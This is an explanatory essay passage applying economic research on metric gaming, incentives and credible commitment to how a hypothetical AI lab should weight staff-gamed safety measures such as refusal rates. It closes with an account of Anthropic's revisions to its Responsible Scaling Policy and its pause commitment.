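The ability to game a metric is sometimes useful to an employer. Someone who can quickly see how to beat a safety test may be well suited to designing the next one. Frankel and Kartik analyse a firm that values both natural quality and gaming ability, and find that their result can reverse, so that the firm does best by promising to put more than the self-consistent weight on the metric. In the example with equal variances, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the firm values. If the firm values the two equally,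 the self-consistent weight is 0.59 and the best weight to promise is 0.63. A higher weight leads to more gaming, so the readings are more informative about who is good at it.

Larkfield might therefore discount the refusal rate when promoting people on the training team, whose job is to make the AI safe, but have less reason to discount a measure of ingenuity when promoting people on the red team. It would still have to ask whether someone who games the lab's own tests can be trusted with them, which the theoretical model doesn't cover.

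### Several metrics

A lab rarely relies on a single metric. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to a decision-maker with several metrics, each of which people can game to a different degree. The paper compares three arrangements. In the first, the decision-maker sees every metric and judges after the fact. In the second, it sees only a combined score, which somebody else calculates with a fixed formula. In the third, it promises in advance how its decision will depend on each metric. Gaming adds the most error in the first arrangement and the least in the third.

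Ball's main example has two metrics that would be equally accurate if nobody gamed them. Suppose that at Larkfield these are the refusal list and the time from report to repair, and that teams differ twice as much in their ability to game the list. The example has no bonus. Solving it gives these weights and errors:

| What the committee does | Weight on repair time | Weight on refusal list | Error |
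|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both metrics at face value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Sees both and judges after the fact | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Sees only a combined score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Promises its weights in advance | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The committee should rely less on the list, but committing to this in advance helps surprisingly little. The error would be 0.333 even without gaming, because both metrics are inaccurate. Gaming raises it to 0.377 when the committee judges after the fact, and the best promise lowers it by only 0.002. Because the committee divides its weight between two metrics, neither gets enough to make gaming very rewarding. With larger stakes, a promise could reduce the error more.

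The combined score is a partial substitute for a promise. If a separate group at Larkfield combined the metrics and showed the committee only the result, the committee couldn't give the list the weight it seems to deserve in hindsight. To make the score right on average, the formula has to compensate by giving repair time slightly more weight than would be justified in hindsight. Combining scores this way works only with two or more metrics, because a committee that knows the formula for a single metric can work backwards to the original reading.

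Ball also shows that a metric needs the largest discount, relative to its best weight in hindsight, when it would be accurate if nobody gamed it but people differ widely in their ability to game it. A fixed list of 1,000 requests fits that description well. A count of serious incidents is noisy even when nobody games it, so it should get a low weight for that reason, with little further discount for gaming.

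In a profile from MIT, where he now teaches, Ball said that "you can't completely eliminate the effects of this strategic behavior", although a different weighting could do better.

### A field experiment in Kenya

*Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) describes the closest thing to a test of these ideas, in which 1,557 people recruited in Nairobi installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to partly by looking at phone use and have lost money to borrowers who worked out the rules.

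The researchers first recorded ordinary behaviour in weeks when nobody had a reason to change it. They then paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call, to find out how easily people could manipulate each one. Sending more texts was easy, while making more calls was much harder. People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour, as the theory requires. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

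In the final weeks, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a characteristic such as a high income. The app used a standard formula based on ordinary behaviour for some people and a formula that allowed for manipulation for others. This table shows how many US cents each high-income formula added to or subtracted from a person's payment.

| Behaviour | Standard formula | Adjusted formula |
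|---|---|---|
| Each outgoing call | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each outgoing text | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each incoming text | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The adjusted formula reduced the weight on outgoing calls by 13% and on outgoing texts by 73%. Ball's analysis would suggest this pattern, because texts cost about a fourteenth as much to manipulate as calls.

If nobody had manipulated anything, the standard formula would have been very slightly better, with a typical payment error of $3.574 against $3.583. When people could see the formula they faced, the adjusted one did better, with an error of $3.484 against $3.675, a reduction of 5%. Averaged over the income task and a similar one for intelligence, the reduction was 4%, and over all the characteristics tested it was 12%. Showing people the formula increased the errors of the standard version by 17% on average but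 those of the adjusted version by only 6%. (An earlier draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), had put these figures at 23% and 8%.)

The experiment is good evidence that a rule that anticipates gaming can beat one that ignores it when real people are paid real money. It is weaker evidence for the size of the benefit, because the income comparison rests on 90 weekly observations for the standard formula and 74 for the adjusted one. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the differences in income, and a lab would hope its refusal rate is much more informative than that.

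More importantly for Larkfield, the experiment compared an adjusted formula with a naive one. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, it compared a weight of 0.59 with a weight of 1. It did not test 0.68, so a sceptical committee might have achieved most of the same gain without committing in advance.

Björkegren and colleagues compared their adjusted formula with one re-estimated after each round of gaming, but only in simulations. With costs based on the Kenyan data, the re-estimated formula came close to the adjusted one after about four rounds and then got worse. In an artificial example with three behaviours, it never settled. It alternated between relying heavily on an easily gamed behaviour and largely ignoring it, and even after 1,000 rounds its error was hundreds of times larger than the adjusted formula's. So the orderly path from 1 to 0.5 to 0.8 and eventually to 0.68 isn't guaranteed.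 A lab that revises its weights every year could keep overcorrecting, and a fixed rule would at least prevent that.

### What the lab has to know

To set a weight in advance, a lab has to predict how much its staff will game the metric. To measure gaming in their own study, Björkegren and colleagues spent weeks paying people to change how they used their phones. They also asked 171 people, including researchers and local staff, to guess how hard it would be for Kenyans to change each behaviour. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Using them in place of the measurements still improved the simulated results substantially for one of the two characteristics, but made little difference for the other.

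A lab that misjudges the ratio of gaming to true gains can end up with a larger error than if it had promised nothing. Suppose the ratio is 1, as in the original example, but Larkfield believes it is 2 and promises a weight of 0.42. The error is then 0.370, compared with 0.318 for a committee that makes no promise and has learned the self-consistent weight from experience. If Larkfield believes the ratio is 0.5 and promises a weight of 0.77, the error is 0.406. In both cases, the promise increases the error by more than the best promise could have reduced it.

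Frankel and Kartik use their model to make a qualitative point and consider only rules in which the estimate rises steadily with the reading, so Larkfield shouldn't copy the 0.59. But it could learn how its own metric behaves before committing to any number, for instance by asking a few engineers to raise the refusal rate with as little effort as possible on a copy of the model that it will never release. If they all raise it by about the same amount, the committee can subtract that amount. If some add half a point and others add five, gaming will do more damage, and the committee will have a rough idea of how much.

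## What does a discount cost in effort and motivation?

A lab loses fairly little by moderately cutting a safety bonus. If the bonus was originally the right size, halving it loses about a quarter of what the lab gained by paying it. The loss from giving the metric less weight in decisions is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much staff care whether their results affect those decisions.

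### Halving the bonus

In the basic example, with one metric and no gaming, Larkfield's best pay weight was 0.6 and its net gain was 4.5, in thousands of dollars. To work out what a smaller bonus would lose, we can borrow the way Liang and Madsen (2024), in *Data and incentives*, value a worker's effort. An amount of effort *e* has a net benefit of e − ½e², where the first term is what the effort produces and the second is what it costs the worker. The best effort is 1, which has a net benefit of ½. A worker who supplies only a fraction *f* of that produces a net benefit of f − ½f², and dividing by ½ gives

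share of the best net gain = 1 − (1 − f)²

Larkfield's bonus follows the same curve, because its staff's effort rises in proportion to the pay weight.

| Share of the best weight | Pay weight | Safety value | Cost of effort | Net gain | Share of net gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 75% |
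| 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 44% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first cuts below the best weight lose the lab almost nothing, because the last unit of effort at that weight is worth no more than the burden it puts on staff. With each further unit the lab gives up, the value of the effort exceeds its burden on staff by more, so the loss grows.

Halving the pay weight halves the safety value, from 9 to 4.5. The net gain falls by a smaller proportion, but only because staff also work less. Whether that is a fair exchange depends on what Larkfield counted when it valued each unit of work on known failures at 3. If it counted only the lawsuits and lost customers that the lab itself would avoid, and the benefit to everyone is 6 per unit, then halving the weight reduces the true net gain from 13.5 to about 7.9, a loss of 42%.

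The formula also assumes that Larkfield starts from the best weight. A lab whose weight is too high gains from a cut. For example, halving a pay weight of 1 would raise Larkfield's net gain from 2.5 to about 4.4. A lab that doesn't know its best weight should probably err on the low side. In the formula, a weight 50% above the best one reduces net gain as much as a weight 50% below it, but the higher weight also encourages more gaming.

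### What the lab gets for the lost effort

A discount reduces effort but makes the metric more informative. *Data and Incentives* (Liang and Madsen, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, notes that an employer who wants both effort and precise forecasts has to give up some of one to get more of the other when people differ in gaming ability.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the terms. As in Frankel and Kartik's example, let true gains and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and let staff game only for the bonus. The share of the metric's variation that reflects true differences in safety is then

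1 / (1 + pay weight²)

This share is 0.74 at a pay weight of 0.6 and 0.92 at 0.3. Halving the bonus therefore reduces the net gain by a quarter and removes more than two-thirds of the misleading variation. Removing the rest of the bonus would eliminate the remaining three-quarters of the gain and raise the share only from 0.92 to 1.

These two figures come from different models. The first includes only honest effort and the second only gaming, and a pay weight of 0.6 may not mean the same thing in both. So Larkfield can't use the comparison to set pay. It does suggest that a moderate cut offers a much better trade-off than abolishing the bonus, at least if staff respond smoothly to money. Some experiments on small payments, described below, suggest that they may not.

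### When results change nothing

A lower decision weight affects the motivation of staff who care what the committee decides. If a team spends a year honestly improving a model and the discount keeps it below the release bar, that work makes no difference to the release decision.

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2004) analyse workers of this kind, such as doctors committed to saving lives and researchers committed to advancing knowledge. A project either succeeds or fails, and the worker's effort is the probability that it succeeds. The worker values success for its own sake as well as for any bonus, which leads to a very simple rule:

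effort = bonus + the worker's own value for success

In this model, a worker's own motivation increases effort as much as a bonus of the same size, so the employer can pay motivated workers a smaller bonus. If the worker has no strong offer elsewhere and values success less than the employer does, the best bonus is half the difference between the values they place on success.

A Larkfield tester's project might be worth 0.6 to the lab and 0.2 to the tester. If the discount makes success matter only six-tenths as much to the tester, that 0.2 falls to 0.12.

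| Tester | Bonus | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values success at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Same tester after the discount, with the old bonus | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Same tester after the discount, with the new best bonus | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The discount reduces this tester's effort by a fifth. Larkfield can recover half of the loss by raising the bonus, but a larger bonus gives the tester more reason to game the metric, which is the problem the discount was meant to solve.

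Leading AI labs compete for staff, so the tester may well have a strong offer elsewhere. In that case, Besley and Ghatak find that effort depends only on the outside offer. The employer must make up any lost motivation in full, so a tester who loses 0.08 of motivation needs a bonus 0.08 higher. Effort stays the same, but a lab that discounts the metric can end up raising the pay weight on it.

A discount reduces testers' motivation more than engineers'. An engineer who fixes a safety failure protects users once the model is released, however much weight the committee gave the metric. A tester's measurements protect users only if someone acts on them, and a discount gives those measurements less influence on the committee's decision. This matters because the committee relies on testers to measure carefully.

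### Experiments on pointless work

In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) tested what happens when people can see that nobody will use their work. They paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter "s" on sheets of random letters. The pay was 55 cents for the first sheet and fell by 5 cents with each sheet after that, and students could stop whenever they liked.

One group wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. For a second group, the experimenter put the sheets on a pile without looking at them. For a third, the experimenter fed them straight into a shredder.

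| What happened to the sheets | Average number completed | Lowest wage students would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and filed | 9.03 | 14.85 cents |
| Put on a pile | 6.77 | 26.14 cents |
| Shredded | 6.34 | 28.29 cents |

Students whose work the experimenter ignored did 25% less of it than the first group. It is more striking that they stopped sooner because nobody was checking their work, so they could have cheated with less risk of being caught. Shredding the sheets reduced the amount of work only slightly further, and that difference could have been due to chance.

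In a second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built identical Lego figures for $2.00 for the first and 11 cents less for each one after that. For half of them, the finished figures collected on the desk. For the others, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2. In the first group, students who built faster also built many more figures (a correlation of 0.84), but this relationship was much weaker in the second (0.25). If Larkfield's staff reacted the same way, its most able people would no longer do much more than the rest, so the lab would lose the most work from them.

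Giving a result a decision weight of 0.6 is much milder than shredding it. The committee still reads the result and acts on it, so Larkfield's staff are in some ways closer to the students whose sheets the experimenter examined. Since most of the damage in the experiment came from ignoring the work, Larkfield could probably avoid much of it by going through the results with the team, asking questions about them and explaining how they were used in the decision. The risk would be greater if the committee announced a discount and then stopped reading the reports closely.

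The experiments are good evidence that people care whether their work has any use, even when it is dull and they have no stake in it. They are weak evidence about the size of the effect at a lab, because the tasks took minutes, the pay was tiny, and nobody's career depended on the result. Safety staff have more reason to keep going, but they also began with a stronger belief that their work mattered, so a discount could discourage them more. Managers may also misjudge the effect. When Ariely and colleagues paid other people to predict the Lego result, most got the direction right, but their average guess was only about half the true difference.

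### Working for a reputation

Staff with no bonus and no special attachment to the mission may still work hard because good results help their careers. The standard account is Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). An engineer's result depends on ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows the engineer's ability, including the engineer, and future pay depends on employers' estimate of it. A better result raises that estimate, so the engineer works harder. Employers expect this extra effort and allow for it when they judge ability, but the engineer still has to work hard because they would mistake a lazy year for a lack of ability.

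How hard the engineer works depends on how much observers learn from the result:

effort = importance of reputation × variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck)

If ability and luck vary equally, each extra point on the result raises the estimate of ability by half a point. If luck varies three times as much as ability, each extra point raises the estimate by a quarter of a point, and effort halves. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows for the general two-period case that effort falls as the signal gets noisier and rises as people become less certain about the worker's ability. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's original mathematics without changing the results qualitatively.

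Promising to discount the metric in promotion decisions reduces this incentive. Suppose the evidence justifies raising the estimate of an engineer's ability by 0.5 for each point on the metric, and Larkfield promises to raise it by only 0.3. If the engineer cares only about reputation inside the lab, effort falls by 40%. Some of that effort would have been real work rather than gaming, and Frankel and Kartik's model leaves out this loss.

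A discount reduces motivation less if other employers can see the results. An engineer who expects to change jobs within two years may have almost as much reason as before to improve the metric, whether by making the system safer or by gaming the measurement.

*Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) notes that employers can pay smaller bonuses when good performance also improves an employee's reputation, but finds a difficulty in relying on this. Where effort affects how much a result reveals about ability, the incentive also depends on how much effort other people expect. For example, if managers assume that testers aren't searching very hard, they will learn little about a tester's skill from a month without findings. The tester's reputation is then safe either way, so the tester has less reason to search. To rule this out, an employer has to set the bonus for the case in which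 reputation helps least. That limits how far Larkfield can cut the red team's incentives on the assumption that professional pride and ambition will replace them.

A lab could instead add some randomness to people's ratings, so that nobody can be sure how much a good number will help. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (2026), which studies how an organisation should turn results into ratings, finds that randomness can't raise effort above what the best ratings achieve, at least when talent and luck follow normal distributions. Randomness might still reduce gaming, but the lab shouldn't expect it to make people work harder.

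### When ignoring information makes people work harder

In the cases discussed so far, a promise to rely less on information has reduced effort, but some economists have found the opposite. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making it easier for an employer to learn about a worker's performance can weaken incentives, because the employer's threats become less credible.

Suppose Larkfield warns an engineer that it will move them to another team if the refusal rate is poor. The rate comes in low, but the manager has followed the work closely and knows that the engineer is very able and had bad luck, so it makes sense to keep them. An engineer who foresees this has less to fear from a low rate and may not work as hard. A manager who knew only the rate would have no reason to relent, so the engineer would believe the threat.

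Liang and Madsen reach a related conclusion about workers who care about their reputations. Extra data can cover attributes, such as creativity, that help predict a worker's lasting quality, or circumstances, such as an illness, that help explain one good or bad result. Under fairly general conditions, using a new attribute lowers average effort and using a new circumstance raises it.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose ability and luck each have a variance of 1, and Larkfield can obtain data that explain half the variance in one or the other. Data on ability might be an engineer's old performance ratings, and data on luck might include how hard this year's model was to train. The engineer's ideal effort is again 1, and the engineer cares as much about reputation as about the burden of effort.

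| What Larkfield knows besides the result | Effort | Error in estimating ability | Net benefit of effort | Net benefit if reputation matters four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Old ratings | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| How hard the model was to train | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | −0.89 |

If Larkfield already knows a lot about the engineer from old ratings, this year's result will hardly change its opinion, so the engineer has less reason to try to improve it. Promising to ignore the ratings raises effort from 0.33 to 0.50, but it also raises the error in Larkfield's estimate of the engineer's ability from 0.33 to 0.50. By contrast, using data about the model's difficulty raises effort, because a result adjusted for bad luck is a better measure of the engineer's ability.

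More effort isn't always better, as the last column shows. When reputation matters four times as much, the engineer's effort with no extra data is 2, twice the ideal, and the benefit of the additional work is no greater than the burden of doing it. Ignoring the old ratings would then be a mistake, because using them brings effort down to 1.33. Liang and Madsen prove that using an attribute improves welfare only if workers care enough about their reputations, and that using a circumstance improves it only if they don't care too much.

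The same logic applies to data about colleagues. In the 2020 version, Liang and Madsen consider people whose results help to predict one another's. If an employer learns about one engineer's ability from the results of similar engineers, the engineer's own result matters less and effort falls. But effort rises when the employer can compare teams that faced the same difficulties and see how much those difficulties affected their results. Larkfield could therefore strengthen incentives by comparing teams that trained the same underlying model, and might weaken them by judging a new hire on how others from the same university performed.

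A rule about which data to ignore may suit the typical engineer but be badly wrong for an unusual one. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, employers start using data on how often workers move house, which has very little direct effect on productivity. The data remove uncertainty about how reliable most workers are, and those workers' effort falls by roughly half. But the data make the 5% who move most often harder to judge, and their effort rises about fivefold.

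None of these findings supports discounting the refusal rate itself. In each case the employer increases effort by ignoring other information so that the worker's latest result carries more weight, whereas Larkfield's discount reduces that weight. The lab could try to offset the lost effort by promising not to look at old ratings, but anything that gives the latest result more weight also gives staff more reason to game it.

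The result most relevant to testers is about honesty rather than effort. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) shows that cutting the flow of information between employer and worker can give the worker more incentive to reveal what only they know. Larkfield depends on testers to report their doubts about a reading. If it uses everything they report against them or their colleagues, they will report less, so a promise not to use certain information in pay decisions could be worth more to the lab than the information itself.

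### Do bonuses drive out the wish to do the work?

All of these models assume that pay doesn't affect a worker's own motivation, though Besley and Ghatak acknowledge that other researchers disagree. If bonuses damage intrinsic motivation (the willingness to do work for its own sake or for the mission), a smaller bonus might reduce effort by less than the formula suggests, or even increase it.

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provides the best-known evidence. It describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of them began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness roughly doubled. Parents apparently began to treat the fine as the price of a service, and they kept arriving late after the centres dropped it.

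In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), students received a fixed fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and some also earned money for each correct answer.

| Extra pay per correct answer | Average number correct |
|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekels (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 |

This result doesn't fit the smooth curve at the start of the section, in which a small bonus is always better than none. Students paid 1 shekel did no worse than those paid 3, but students paid 0.1 did worse than those paid more or nothing. If Larkfield's staff were like these students, a bonus of $1,000 a point could safely fall to $400, but a bonus of $30 might be worse than none. However, each student saw only one rate of pay, and people who have just lost a large reward may respond differently to a small one.

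Bénabou and Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) proposes that money can reduce effort because of what workers infer from the offer. An employer often knows more about a task than the worker does, so a generous bonus may suggest that the task is unpleasant or that the employer doubts the worker will do it without extra pay. The bonus still increases effort while it lasts, but it leaves the worker with a lower opinion of the job. On this view, Larkfield's safety bonus could make new engineers think of safety as a chore that people do only for money.

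Psychologists have studied the question for longer and disagree sharply about it. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that people who had received a tangible reward for an interesting task were less inclined to continue with it once the rewards stopped. The effect was modest for rewards that depended on performance, at about 0.28 standard deviations. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) reviewed much the same literature but found harm mainly where the task was interesting and the reward had little to do with how well people did it. On dull tasks, they found that rewards could increase interest.

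Deci and colleagues would expect Larkfield's bonus to do some damage to motivation, because looking for new ways to break an AI model is interesting work. Cameron and colleagues might expect little damage, because the bonus depends closely on results. Both reviews relied heavily on what people did in their free time after the rewards had ended, whereas Larkfield's bonus returns every year.

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) later reviewed studies of performance itself, covering more than 200,000 people. They found that intrinsic motivation still predicted better performance when people also had incentives. It predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. That fits the difference between fixing failures on a list, where quantity counts, and looking for unknown ones, which depends more on careful and imaginative thinking. On this evidence,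 crowding out is a real but usually modest risk, and a better argument against metric-based pay for the red team than for the engineers who repair reported flaws.

A discount may not repair the harm. The Israeli parents didn't become punctual again when the fine ended, and Larkfield's engineers might still think of safety as something the lab pays extra for, even after it stops paying. A lab that has never paid a safety bonus is therefore better off than one that has to withdraw it. Giving the metric less weight in decisions does even less to repair the harm, because the bonus stays the same and staff can see that the lab doesn't fully trust the metric it pays them on.

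### Would staff take a discount as distrust?

Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) reports a classic experiment on distrust. One player, the worker, received 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker chose, the employer could impose a minimum. With a minimum of 10, workers gave 17.5 points on average when the employer imposed it and 23.0 when the employer didn't. With a minimum of 5 the averages were 12.2 and 25.1, and with a minimum of 20 they were 25.4 and 26.7. Many workers saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less than they would have given freely.

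The smallest minimum did the most damage because it insulted people without forcing them to do much. Something similar could happen to a lab that announces a slight discount, say from 1 to 0.95. The discount would hardly reduce gaming, but everyone would still learn that the lab suspects them.

In other ways a discount is less insulting than a minimum, because it doesn't restrict what staff can do and scientists are used to colleagues who doubt their numbers. Who imposes the rule also matters. Workers gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when the employer did. In a later version of the game, in which the players had an informal agreement, the harm disappeared when the minimum bound both of them. Larkfield could therefore apply the same discount to the figures that determine its executives' bonuses.

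Ariely and colleagues suggest that the effect of monitoring depends on how an employer frames it. The students whose sheets the experimenter examined were the most closely supervised, and they worked the longest. Close attention can show interest as well as suspicion, so engineers who achieved a 98% reading may be pleased when a committee asks detailed questions about it.

An advance rule has an advantage over a second look, because engineers have less reason to take offence at hearing in January that the committee will count 60% of any team's gain than at hearing in December that it doubts their team's 98%. But the students in these experiments met strangers for about an hour, while Larkfield's teams will work with the committee for years. They will judge the rule partly by how the committee treats them when an honest result falls just short of the bar.

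## Would anyone believe the promise?

Staff have good reason to doubt a promised discount, because the lab will want to break the promise once it has worked. If staff believe it, they game the metric less, and the reading reflects safety more closely. The committee would then get a more accurate estimate by giving the reading more weight than promised, about 0.74 instead of 0.59 in Frankel and Kartik's example. Staff who foresee this will keep gaming the metric, so the promise will have no effect on them.

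### Good plans that don't last

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce stops being the best plan to follow once other people have acted on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If the government could convince people that it would never pay for flood protection, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

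At each moment, the government in this example does what is best given what has already happened, so it isn't being dishonest. Larkfield's committee would be in the same position in December. It would be holding back a model that, by its own best estimate, is above the bar, and its members could break the promise with a clear conscience.

A promise about the pay weight is easier to believe than one about the decision weight. Larkfield can write $400 a point into its bonus contracts, and anyone who receives less can complain or sue. Nobody has a contract that entitles them to a particular decision weight. Once the work is done, the lab also has no reason to pay more than it promised.

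The staff who could most easily notice a breach may also profit from it. If the committee quietly gives a 98% reading a weight of 0.75, the model passes and the engineer with $1 million of shares gains $30,000. That engineer is unlikely to protest, but will remember next year that the committee didn't keep to the discount it promised.

### What future trust is worth

A lab that deals with the same staff every year has a reason to keep its word, because it will want them to believe the next promise too. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed this in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). In their model, a firm pays one bonus by formula on a distorted metric and promises another based on a manager's judgement of what the worker really contributed. No court can enforce the second bonus, so at the end of the year the firm could save money by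 claiming that good work was poor. If it does, workers never believe such a promise again. The firm therefore keeps its word only if

value of future trust > gain from breaking the promise now

In Frankel and Kartik's example, breaking the promise once reduces the committee's error that year from 0.289 to 0.258, a gain of 0.031. If staff then stop believing the committee, its error in every later year is 0.318 instead of 0.289, a loss of 0.029 each year. By this condition, the committee should keep its promise as long as it values next year's accuracy at least slightly more than half as much as this year's.

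This test looks easy to pass because it assumes that the stakes are the same every year. Suppose each year counts for 90% as much as the one before. All the future losses together are then worth about nine times one year's loss, or 0.26. If a release matters more than about eight times as much as an ordinary one, the lab gains more than that by breaking its promise. The promise is therefore least believable for the lab's most important model.

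The condition also fails if the relationship may not last. Suppose that each year the lab and its staff have only an even chance of facing a similar decision the next year. Next year then counts for 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of this year, which is too little. This is a serious problem in AI, where engineers change employers often and a test may be obsolete within a year. If everyone knows which release will be the last, the promise has no force for that release. Breaking it at the release before would then lose no trust, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release.

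Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found that a good fallback can make a promise harder to keep. A firm with a fairly accurate formula loses little when workers stop trusting its judgement, so it has less reason to keep its word. Larkfield has a good fallback, since a sceptical committee that promises nothing does almost as well as one that promises the best weight.

Suppose cleaner readings are worth $3 million a year to Larkfield. At an interest rate of 10%, receiving that amount every year forever is worth $30 million today. If breaking the promise gets a model out two months earlier and earns $40 million, a lab that cares only about money will break it. But staff who see the lab break one promise may also doubt its promises about pay or about protecting people who report problems, so the trust at stake could be worth much more than $30 million.

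### Scepticism that a lab can't abandon

A lab might do better to limit in advance what it can find out. *Organizing Data Analytics* (Alonso and Câmara, 2021) develops a theory of "credible scepticism". In this theory, a manager always wants to expand a project, while the chief executive wants to expand it only if it is good. People on the manager's side design the test and report the result, and they can misreport it, though doing so has some downside for them. The chief executive decides beforehand how thoroughly to audit the report.

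A perfect audit would prevent all misreporting, but the people who design the test would then make it just informative enough to win approval. Suppose 90 of every 150 models are safe, and Larkfield's committee will release a model only if it is at least 90% sure the model is safe. The training team can design a test that all 90 safe models pass, along with 10 of the 60 unsafe ones. Of the 100 models that pass, 90% are safe, so the committee releases them all.

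Alonso and Câmara's best arrangement uses two imperfect audits. Applied to Larkfield, it works like this:

| | Perfect audit | Two imperfect audits |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that really pass the test | 10 | 0 |
| Unsafe models that staff report as passing | 10 | 60 |
| Left after an internal check corrects five in six false reports | – | 10 |
| Unsafe models released, after an outside audit that works ten times in eleven | 10 | about 1 |

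The team accepts the strict test because the committee is now suspicious of any pass it can't verify. With the weak test, honest passes are only just convincing, so if even a little misreporting were possible, the committee would reject every pass the outside audit hadn't confirmed. With either test, the team would get about 91 of the 150 models released, so it loses nothing by choosing the strict one. If the outside audit worked slightly less often, the team would prefer the strict test.

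This arrangement has the same weakness as a promised discount. Once the team has designed a strict test, the committee will want to audit everything, and a team that expects this will go back to the weak test. Alonso and Câmara assume that the chief executive can't add resources after announcing the level of auditing. Larkfield could imitate this by hiring its auditors in January for a fixed number of hours. It would also have to keep the results of the internal check from the committee, or the team would return to the weak test.

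The theory is a useful reason to have different people design and run a test, which Alonso and Câmara also recommend in this setting. It is less persuasive as a reason to cut back on audits, because it assumes that the team can design any test it likes without using time or money. The conclusion can also reverse if the committee has a third option, such as withdrawing last year's model as well. And after a serious incident, a lab would struggle to explain why it had deliberately left some safety reports unchecked.

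### Anthropic's promise to pause

The closest documented case at an AI developer involved a much larger promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. The company promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

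The promise had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also let it do so if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the policy's threshold for models that could automate AI research, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it released version 3 of the policy, which replaced this threshold with a higher one and dropped the promise to pause.

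Version 3 kept the protections already in place. Stronger ones, such as security against hackers backed by a powerful state, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

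Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason that applies more directly to Larkfield. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have needed protections it couldn't build in time, and so might have had to pause for years. Karnofsky felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the protections were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he expected staff would find it easier to report risks honestly if an unwelcome finding had less drastic consequences.

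Karnofsky credited the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, a goal that proved difficult but achievable. But when the goal was out of reach, the commitment put pressure on the risk assessment instead. A discount could fail in the same way. If the promised weight is so low that no realistic result meets the threshold, staff will try to change the rule or the test.

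Critics replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can revise its promise whenever it likes. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collects much of this criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once rebuked a critic for doubting the conditions for a pause, calling them "very clear". After the change, Hubinger said he had described where the lines were and hadn't claimed that they would never move. Another employee defended the new version as a search for the most useful firm commitments. Habryka answered that a company can't find these by making firm commitments and then swapping them, because commitments it is only trying out aren't firm.

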